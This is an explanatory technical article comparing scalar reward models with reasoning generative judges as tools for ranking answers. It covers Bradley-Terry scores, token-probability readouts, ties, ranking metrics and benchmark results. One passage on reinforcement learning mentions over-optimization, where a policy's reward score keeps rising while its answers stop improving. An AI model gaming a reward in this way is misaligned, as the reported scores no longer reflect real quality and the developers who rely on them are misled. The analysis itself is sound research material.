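# Generative reward models that reason versus scalar reward models as ranking instruments

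## What are scalar and generative reward models, and where does the score come from?

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt. Developers of language models need one because no formula measures most of what they want from an answer, such as being helpful or well explained, and because a training run produces too many answers for people to read. They collect a limited number of judgements from human labellers, a stronger model or an answer key, and train the reward model to predict them. The trained model then judges the remaining answers. Developers use its scores to pick the best of several answers, or as the reward when they train another language model by reinforcement learning.

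Reward models come in two main families. A scalar reward model outputs a single real number. A generative reward model, also called a judge, is a language model that gives its verdict as text. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

A single arithmetic problem is enough to compare scalar and generative reward models. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) discusses a school question about Tim, who replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The question asks how much Tim saves. Answer A prices the Hulu and Disney Plus bundle at $16, adds Netflix to get $26, and correctly concludes that he saves $34. Answer B overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8, and concludes that he saves $42. Answer B is a real model output and reads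 quite convincingly.

### One number from a scalar head

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer turns an internal vector into a probability for every token that could come next. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a small layer that turns the same vector into a single number. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a reward model of this kind. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually run the prompt and the answer through the model together and apply the head to the vector at the last token.

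The training data are mostly pairs. A labeller reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the labeller chose A, the training loss for the pair is −log σ(r_A − r_B). Suppose the head scores A at 1.9 and B at 0.7. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.46, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap in the labelled direction. The adjustment is strong when the order is wrong and weakens as the gap grows in the right direction.

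Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change. Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A score of 1.9 therefore has no meaning on its own. It isn't the probability that A is correct, and it doesn't show that A is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 1.5, because the training pairs don't set a common zero point for the two prompts. The offsets between prompts are not entirely random, since one network scores all of them, but *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT team set the zero point by adding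 a bias so that answers written by its labellers scored zero on average.

Doubling both scores widens the gap to 2.4 and raises the probability to 0.92, so the size of the gap predicts how reliably people would prefer one answer to the other. The formula has no outcome for a tie, the first limitation listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Because every labeled pair has a winner, two equally good answers can get nearly equal scores only if the labels on similar pairs roughly balance out.

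Some scalar models learn instead from right-or-wrong labels or numeric ratings, as described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In both cases, the score is meaningful on its own, not only in comparison with other scores. The scalar verifier that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline learned from right-or-wrong labels, so its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Such an estimate can be precise but badly wrong, as when the verifier gave 0.999 to Answer B, which is incorrect.

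### Four readouts from a judge

A judge keeps its word-predicting layer. The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt that explains how to judge. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. With that prompt, the model has to write a short explanation and then the letter A, B or C, where C means a tie.

A judge draws its written verdict from a probability distribution over tokens, and the user can read that distribution as well as the text. The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for a judge that answers three different questions without reasoning first.

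| Question to the judge | Verdict token | Answer A ($34) | Answer B ($42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| | 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Is this answer correct? | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| | No | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Which of the two is better? | the answer's letter | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the judge always writes its most likely token as the rating, both answers get a 4 and the pair is a tie. If it samples a token instead, the ratings vary from run to run. With these probabilities, A scores higher 48% of the time, B scores higher 21% of the time, and they tie 31% of the time. The written rating must also be extracted from the judge's text. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, a program extracts an integer from 1 to 10 and records a 5 after three failed attempts.

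The **expected rating** is the sum of each rating k multiplied by its probability, Σ k · p(k). Answer A gets 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.39 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.01, and Answer B gets 3.55. This breaks the tie without changing the judge or its distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found this kind of average more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

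The method assumes that the judge was about to write a rating at the position where the user reads the probabilities, but this may be false. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined G-Eval, a method that has a language model rate summaries, on seven models and four rating questions. In all 44,800 cases, the most likely token at the position G-Eval scores was not a permitted rating. A common remedy is to drop all tokens except the ratings and rescale the ratings' probabilities to sum to 1, as in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026). This always yields a usable number, but it doesn't show that the number reflects a rating the model would have given.

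**The probability of "yes".** Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Here that gives 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, although the written verdict would be "Yes" for both. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the sigmoid to log P(Yes) − log P(No). For Answer A, that difference is log(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, which the sigmoid turns back into 0.80. The two scores differ only when some of the probability goes to tokens other than "Yes" and "No".

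The first three readouts are pointwise, meaning the judge scores each answer alone, whereas in **pairwise judging** it sees both answers together. In the example, the written verdict is A and the token-probability score is 0.70. A Bradley-Terry model computes the same kind of quantity from its two scores, but the judge produces it directly, so neither answer has a score of its own. Ranking a larger set therefore takes a tournament. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout, which needs 31 comparisons to find a winner among 32 answers, and a round robin, which needs 496 and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings.

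### What a trace changes

When a judge reasons first, its final token depends on the prompt, the answer and the reasoning it sampled, called a trace. Zhang and colleagues still use the probability of "Yes" as the score, but they compute it at the end of the trace, so different traces for the same answer can give different scores.

Take Answer B again. Suppose three traces in four work through the word "each" and end with a 0.02 probability of "Yes", while the fourth repeats the mistake and ends at 0.98. The judge's overall probability is the average over traces, 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.26. Yet no single trace produces 0.26. A user who samples one trace gets 0.02 or 0.98. *G-VEval* (2024), which describes a judge for image and video captions, writes the general formula: the probability of a score is its probability after each possible piece of reasoning, weighted by how likely that reasoning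 is. One trace is a fair stand-in for the average only if the traces mostly agree. (The narrowing of the distribution once the judge has committed to one trace is called sharpening.)

Zhang and colleagues therefore sample 32 traces by default and average the scores. The real Answer B averaged 0.0015, while the scalar verifier gave it 0.999. On a harder algebra problem, whose solution simplifies an expression incorrectly, the scalar verifier gave 0.827 and the averaged judge gave 0.438. A middling average can come from traces that are each close to certain. For example, 14 traces scoring almost exactly 1 and 18 scoring almost exactly 0 would average 0.438. The paper does not report the individual scores, so this split is a guess.

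### How judges learn to reason

The first judges relied on prompting alone. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers then moved to fine-tuning on example judgements, and more recently to reinforcement learning on verdicts that a program can check.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the last two. First, a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes traces justifying the labelled choices in a set of pairs. The reward model learns to reproduce about 8,700 of these traces, each ending in the correct verdict. It then writes its own traces and receives +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes the successful traces more likely. The *Reward Reasoning Model* team skipped the imitation stage but started from models that had already learned to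 reason from DeepSeek-R1. It used about 420,000 pairs and allowed no ties.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the +1/−1 reward pushes verdicts towards certainty even where people disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.70 probability that A is preferred. Under the +1/−1 reward, a judge that writes "A" 70% of the time gets 0.16 on average, while one that always writes "A" gets 0.40. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which should reduce this effect somewhat.

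### What the scores are for

In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a standard set of school problems with solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and selection by their reasoning judge raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Because all the answers belong to one prompt, only the order of their scores matters, especially at the top. The scale of a Bradley-Terry score and its lack of a zero point don't affect the choice. If a judge gives both of Tim's answers a 4, the choice between them is random.

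Reinforcement learning uses the number itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of these algorithms use the difference between a score and the policy's usual score. If A and B were the whole batch, scalar scores of 1.9 and 0.7 would put A 0.6 above the average and B 0.6 below it, so training would push A up and B down. Two written scores of 4 would push neither. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The InstructGPT team did this to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving when judged by a more trusted measure.

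### What the benchmarks count

Running a training experiment to test one reward model is expensive, so researchers mostly use benchmarks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, selected so that the preference has a checkable reason, such as a bug in the code. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, by any margin. Guessing gets 50%.

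*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. One of its six parts, Ties, also measures the size of the gaps between scores. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model does well if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

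Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning, so accuracy on pairs is evidently only part of what makes a good training signal. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, and some top scorers did poorly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

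*Reward Reasoning Model* compares a judge that reasons before answering with one trained on the same data and base models to answer directly. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored higher on the reasoning part of RewardBench (98.3 against 90.9) but lower on its hard chat questions (81.1 against 85.1). Overall, the two were almost level, at 91.2 for the reasoning judge and 90.4 for the direct one.

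None of these figures measures how finely a judge can grade. Suppose a third answer to Tim's problem, C, also reaches $34 but leaves out the working. After a reasoning trace, the judge might put nearly all its probability on 5 for both A and C, and on 1 for B. It would now clearly separate B from A, which it barely did before, but it could no longer rank A above C. Taking the expected rating would not help, because hardly any probability is left on the other ratings. *RRC* (2026), a study of generative reward models in reinforcement learning, reports a similar effect, finding that the probabilities of the preference tokens "often collapse" with explicit reasoning.

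Reasoning may improve a model's judgement while its scores become coarser, so judgement and score resolution need separate tests. The cause of a loss in resolution is harder to find, because a typical comparison between a reasoning judge and a scalar reward model changes the score format, the presence of reasoning and the training all at once, and any of the three could make scores coarse.

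## What must a score get right for best-of-n selection?

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores within one prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-n, whatever values its scores take.

Real reward models get some pairs wrong, and mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work this out with percentiles in *Whether or Where?*. If all the answers a model might give to a prompt are ranked by score, an answer's position u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The chance that n random answers all fall below u is uⁿ. With n = 4, the winner comes from above the 84th percentile half the time. With n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1%. A reward model that misjudged only that top 1% would have almost the same average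 accuracy, but about half of its choices at n = 64 would come from the region it misjudges.

### Measuring the choice itself

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proposes measures that fit best-of-n selection. All but the tie rate need a trusted quality label for each answer.

- The tie rate is the share of answer pairs that receive exactly the same score.
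- Within-prompt correlation is the correlation between scores and labels after subtracting each prompt's average from both.
- Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge's highest-scoring answer is really the best one, with a random draw to settle ties.
- Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

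In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score has a top-1 accuracy of 25% and a recovery of 0%. A second judge swaps the best two answers but otherwise ranks them correctly. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, but it picks the 0.70 answer, so its recovery is −27%. A third judge puts the 0.90 answer first and reverses the other three. It orders half of the pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing, but its recovery is 100%.

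### Agreement pooled over prompts

A more common check is to correlate scores with labels over all prompts at once. This correlation can be high even when the judge misranks the answers to every prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.9. Two answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 0.2 and 0.3. The pooled correlation is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse answer both times. The correlation is high because the judge scores answers to the easy prompt above answers to the hard one, but best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

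Real judges show a milder form of this. For a GPT-5 judge, Landesberg measured a correlation between scores and labels of 0.47 over all prompts and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Including a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the pooled correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the other answers. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges with functions that never reverse their order, pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

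The gap between pooled and within-task results isn't always large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a language model that scores software patches written by a coding agent. Iyengar measured AUC, the probability that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

Scalar reward models may have the opposite problem. Bradley-Terry training doesn't set a common zero point across prompts, so such a model could rank the answers to each prompt well and still have a low pooled correlation. Comparing the two on pooled correlation would then unfairly favour the judge.

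### Ties and Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, avoids the pooling problem if it is computed separately for each prompt. Its numerator is the number of pairs the judge orders correctly minus the number it reverses. Tau-a divides this by the number of all pairs. Tau-b divides it by the square root of (pairs the judge doesn't tie) × (pairs the labels don't tie), which is smaller when there are ties.

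Suppose three answers rank A, B, C from best to worst, and a yes/no judge accepts A and B and rejects C. The judge correctly places A and B above C but ties A with B, so tau-a is 2/3 and tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. Yet it picks A only half the time, because it has to break the tie at random.

Tau-a counts a tied pair as zero, which is its average value under random tie-breaking. Tau-b penalizes ties less. This difference can reverse a comparison of score formats. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same answers in five formats. By tau-b, an accept/reject verdict was the best format for two of the judges and second best for the third. By tau-a and by top-1 agreement, it was the worst format for two of the three. The accept/reject format left the top score tied in 77–78% of prompts.

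Even tau-a doesn't give extra weight to the top of the ranking. A judge that orders the three answers a, c, b has a tau of only 1/3 in both versions, even though it always picks a.

*Reward Engine* (2026) uses a fixed reward to choose between outputs of tool-using agents. Its agreement measure gives ties full credit, because it counts a pair as agreement unless the reward reverses the benchmark grader's order. Agreement was about 82% on one benchmark and 81% on another, but selection recovered only 26% and 39% of the gap between random and perfect choice. A reward that gave every output the same score would reach 100% agreement and recover none of that gap. Landesberg instead counts each tie as half an agreement, which is the average result of choosing at random from that pair.

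### The ceiling of a yes/no verdict

Ties limit how accurate selection with a yes/no judge can be, however many answers are sampled. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. All 41 have the same score, so the user picks one at random, and it is correct with probability 27/41, or about 66%. Sampling more answers doesn't raise this probability, because it adds correct and wrong answers to the accepted group in the same proportion.

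Iyengar gives the exact formula for any n. Let a be the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted (0.27 here), and s the probability that it is accepted at all (0.41). If the system submits nothing when the judge rejects every answer, then

P(correct answer submitted) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor soon approaches 1, which leaves a/s, the judge's precision. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already shown that false positives cap the accuracy of resampling, however much compute is used. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to measure how much a language model helps as a verifier.

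The ceiling depends on the question as well as the judge. With the same acceptance rates, the ceiling would be 91% on a question the model answers correctly 70% of the time, and 19% on one it answers correctly 5% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to call a judge several times and take a majority vote. According to Iyengar's analysis, this raises the ceiling only if it lowers the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to that of correct ones. Iyengar tested voting by drawing judges at random from a group of eight. On the competition problems of MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate hardly changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, so further calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science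 questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate at n = 64 by 4.8 percentage points.

### A finer score can beat the ceiling or miss it

Suppose the judge instead writes a rating from 1 to 5, and the answers it used to accept get a 4 or a 5. That group still contains 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, but the result at large n depends on which of them get a 5. For example, one hypothetical judge gives a 5 to 50% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, while another gives a 5 to 10% of each. For simplicity, both give all remaining answers a 1.

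Another of Iyengar's formulas gives the probability that the pick is correct. For each rating, it multiplies the chance that this rating is the highest among the n answers by the share of answers with that rating that are correct, then sums the products. If the yes/no judge rejects every answer, the pick here is random.

| n | At least one answer is correct | Yes/no judge | First 1–5 judge | Second 1–5 judge |
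|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 65% | 52% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 89% | 39% |
| 64 | 100% | 66% | 91% | 30% |

The first judge far exceeds the yes/no ceiling. The second improves at first, then gets worse until its picks are no better than random. Merging its 4s and 5s into a single "yes" would improve it, because its 4s are much more reliable than its 5s.

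Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove the general rule for answers that are either correct or wrong. At large n, the odds that the pick is correct equal the original odds times the ratio of how often correct answers reach the very top scores to how often wrong ones do. In the example, the original odds are 0.3/0.7, and the ratio is 4.5 for the yes/no judge (90% against 20%), 25 for the first 1–5 judge and 1 for the second. For a continuous score, the ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. This curve plots the share of correct answers above a threshold against the share of wrong ones as the threshold falls.

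At n = 2, by contrast, the result depends only on the AUC and the model's original accuracy. The three judges have AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.82, which is why their results in the second row are close. Dorner and colleagues conclude that results at large n can't be predicted from results at small n. On a school maths problem, they found that several verifiers did almost equally well up to n = 3 but differed at larger n. They also prove that more samples can hurt only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that some band of high scores has a lower ratio of correct to wrong answers than a band below it.

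In theory, whether a reward model has such a flaw at the top depends on the kind of errors it makes. Gui and colleagues show that a larger n never hurts if the score is true quality plus independent bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The same holds for Laplace noise, where large errors are more common, but the gains level off short of the best possible quality. Selection eventually becomes no better than random choice only if the noise has much heavier tails, as in a Student-t distribution, because an extreme score then carries no information about the answer. When they tested 65 combinations of tasks and trained reward models with 32 answers per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted them about as well as a measure of the top scores alone. These results are reassuring for moderate n, but a pool of 32 answers can hardly reveal a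 defect confined to the top 1%.

Iyengar directly compares two ways of selecting among real answers, all written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One picks the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, and the other picks at random among answers that a judge accepted. On MATH-500, the answer with the top Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, while a single judge call reached 46–49%. The GPQA result shows that a coarse verdict can select better than a fine score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of score resolution because the two methods differ in other ways too.

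### Benchmark accuracy and selection gain

A high score on a pairwise benchmark doesn't guarantee a large gain from selection, even though these benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had ten judges choose among ten answers from the same model in mathematics, code and instruction following. It measured the gain on a scale where 0 is the quality of the model's default answer (produced without random sampling) and 1 is perfect selection. Two versions of the judge Skywork-Critic, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, yet the smaller one gained 0.039 and the larger one 0.177. Four of the ten judges scored below zero, so keeping the default answer would have been better than selecting with those judges.

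Zhou and colleagues suggest that the way RewardBench builds its pairs is partly responsible. The two answers in a pair come from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style or formatting. In best-of-n, all the answers come from one model, so such clues are scarcer. Landesberg's audit shows how much easy pairs can raise a judge's measured accuracy. Excluding ties, the judge ordered 98% of pairs correctly when one answer was deliberately unhelpful, but only 68% when both were ordinary attempts.

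*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how they ranked in best-of-n selection. The rank correlation was 0.09 for two existing benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Malik and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results, and they consider their benchmark a useful guide for choosing a reward model for selection. One likely reason for the correlation is that most of the benchmark's questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, which makes them best-of-4 problems scored by top-1 accuracy. Even with a high correlation across 113 models, the benchmark may rank close competitors unreliably.

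In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scalar heads on frozen vision-language models, and the order of close competitors differed between selection and the benchmark VL-RewardBench. On hard questions about images, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model selected better than the one on an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, although it scored lower on VL-RewardBench. They then trained a head on correct and incorrect answers from the models it would be selecting for. It was the best of three heads at choosing captions that don't mention absent objects, but the worst on VL-RewardBench (61.5%, against 66.9% and 68.2%). The caption result needs some caution because the metric used to measure success also supplied some of the training labels.

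Li and colleagues found that the gain depended largely on the set of answers. On two standard sets of image questions, the generator's most common answer was usually a good choice, and taking it beat their scalar head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On the hard questions, where the most common answer was wrong 32% of the time, the scalar heads beat this method by 7 to 11 points.

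## How fine are written scores, token-probability scores and scalar-head scores?

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 possible scores, but a judge that only ever writes 70, 80 or 90 uses three of them. Counting the different scores a judge writes can also mislead, because a score it gave once counts as much as one it gave a thousand times. Gondara and colleagues instead calculate an effective number of levels:

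effective levels = 1 / Σ p(s)²

Here p(s) is the share of answers that receive score s. The sum is the probability that two random answers have the same score, so the effective number of levels is 1 divided by the tie rate. A judge that uses five ratings equally often has five effective levels. A judge that gives a 5 to half of the answers, a 4 to 30% and a 3 to 20% has 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

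### Written scores with reasoning off

Gondara and colleagues used this measure in an experiment that varied only the score format. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models. Each judge scored every answer in five formats, with reasoning off, at most 16 tokens per verdict, and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

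In the first three formats, the judge saw one answer at a time and replied with accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the anchored format, it compared each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt. In the tournament format, it compared every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer's score was its average result. The ranges below cover the three judges. The last column shows how often the judge's top answer was also a top answer by GPT-4's ratings. A random choice would match 36% of the time.

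| Format | Tie rate | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Top answer matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many possible scores as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels. The 0–100 scale has 9 to 12 effective levels when they are calculated with Shannon entropy, which gives rare scores more weight. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 scores. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's, and four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) made up 70% of DeepSeek's.

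Format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates across the 15 combinations of format and judge, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.4%. Format's share is large partly because a score with two possible values must tie at least half of all random pairs. The judges also used similar shares of each scale. Each judge's number of effective levels was at least 66% of the number available on the two short scales, and 7–10% on the 0–100 scale.

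The tie rates in the table come from comparing random answers from the whole pool, usually to different prompts. Ties are more common in best-of-n, which compares answers to the same prompt. If a judge scored four answers independently and used seven levels equally often, the top score would be tied 27% of the time. DeepSeek had 7.0 effective levels on the 0–100 scale and about four answers per prompt, but its top score was tied in 45% of prompts. This is probably because answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores and because DeepSeek often gives high scores such as 85.

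The finer scale led to better choices, as measured by agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. With every judge, the 0–100 scale matched GPT-4's choice more often than the 1–5 scale, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

The tournament had the most effective levels and the fewest ties at the top, but it picked worse than the 0–100 scale with all three judges. With Nemotron, it was barely better than a random choice. Some of its fine distinctions came from the order in which the judge saw the answers, because the first answer on the list was always shown first. With four answers, Nemotron's winner was the first on the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's was the last 44.6% of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%.

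### Does the format matter after training?

Gondara and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format affects models trained on the selected answers. They used DeepSeek's scores to keep the best answer to each prompt, and then the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They fine-tuned 66 small models on these sets and several comparison sets, and had four other judges evaluate the models on 300 new prompts.

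At the 50% level, training on selected answers generally gave better models than training on random ones, but no format beat another under more than one of the four evaluating judges. Shared training data doesn't explain this, because the sets that two formats selected at the 10% level overlapped by only 2% on average.

The models trained on accept/reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, and worse than those trained on 0–100 selections in 11 of 12. The comparisons share prompts and training sets, so they are not independent. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more in win rate, and the authors say that they did not detect an ordering of the formats, not that none exists. The result is also weak evidence about best-of-n, where the user receives the selected answer itself, because a training run averages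 over hundreds of selected answers and may be much less sensitive to a few poor choices.

### Sampled scores vary and bunch near the top

Greedy decoding gives the same score every time, but sampled ratings vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judges rated a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings per answer. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. The judges wrote feedback before each rating, so differences in the feedback may explain part of the variation.

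The ratings also bunched near the top of the 10-point scale. Preferred answers often averaged above 8, and two of the larger judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look good when a judge sees them in isolation.

They measured the resulting ties by comparing the ratings with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires a higher rating for the preferred answer, while lenient agreement also accepts a tie, so the difference between the two is the tie rate. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B reached 50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement, so it gave both answers the same rating in 42.5% of the pairs. InternLM2.5 20B reached 16.9% and 85.9%, a tie rate of 69%.

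Moving to a 10-point scale reduced the 12 judges' average tie rate from 53% to 36%. But if each tied pair counts as half right, average accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%, so most of the new distinctions were little better than chance. Llama 3 70B improved from 71% to 75%, while InternLM2.5 stayed at 51%.

This result is less favourable to finer scales than Gondara and colleagues' result, and sampling is a likely reason. Random variation that a 5-point scale would often hide can change a rating on a 10-point scale. The published 10-point prompt also contains a mistake that may have added noise. Its rubric runs from 1 to 10, but its instructions specify an integer between 1 and 5.

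### What the written score leaves out

Both answers to Tim's problem got a written 4 but had different expected ratings. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, give a general proof that such cases exist, using pairs of distributions like this one:

- Answer 1: P(4) = 0.90 and P(5) = 0.10, so the written score is 4 and the expected rating is 4.1.
- Answer 2: P(4) = 0.60 and P(5) = 0.40, so the written score is 4 and the expected rating is 4.4.

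The proof doesn't show that Answer 2 is better. The expected rating can also hide differences. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and a judge that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both have an expected rating of 4.

In a real example from Wang and colleagues, a judge rated a travel blog post about Hawaii after writing a short explanation. It gave a probability of 0.62 to a 3 and 0.38 to a 4, with almost none to the other ratings. The written score would be 3, while the expected rating is 3.38.

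A test of the method measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its verdict when it compares the answers directly. For Llama-3.1-70B, written scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with the direct verdict in 23.3% of pairs. Using the expected rating instead reduced this to 17.1% on the same scale and 14.9% on a 100-point scale.

Some of this improvement comes simply from breaking ties. A tie between two scores counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove some conflicts. The gain in accuracy was less clear. On the 5-point scale, the new score was closer than the written score to the reference rating in 45–57% of cases, depending on the judge.

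### Expected ratings, "yes" probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues compared written ratings with three scores taken from inside the judge: the expected rating on a scale from 0 to 10, the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether an answer is good, and the output of a probe. The probe is a small classifier they trained on the judge's internal activations at the point where it would write its verdict. The table shows the average share of pairs each method ordered correctly on ten benchmarks, with ties between written ratings broken at random.

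| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Expected rating, 0–10 | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

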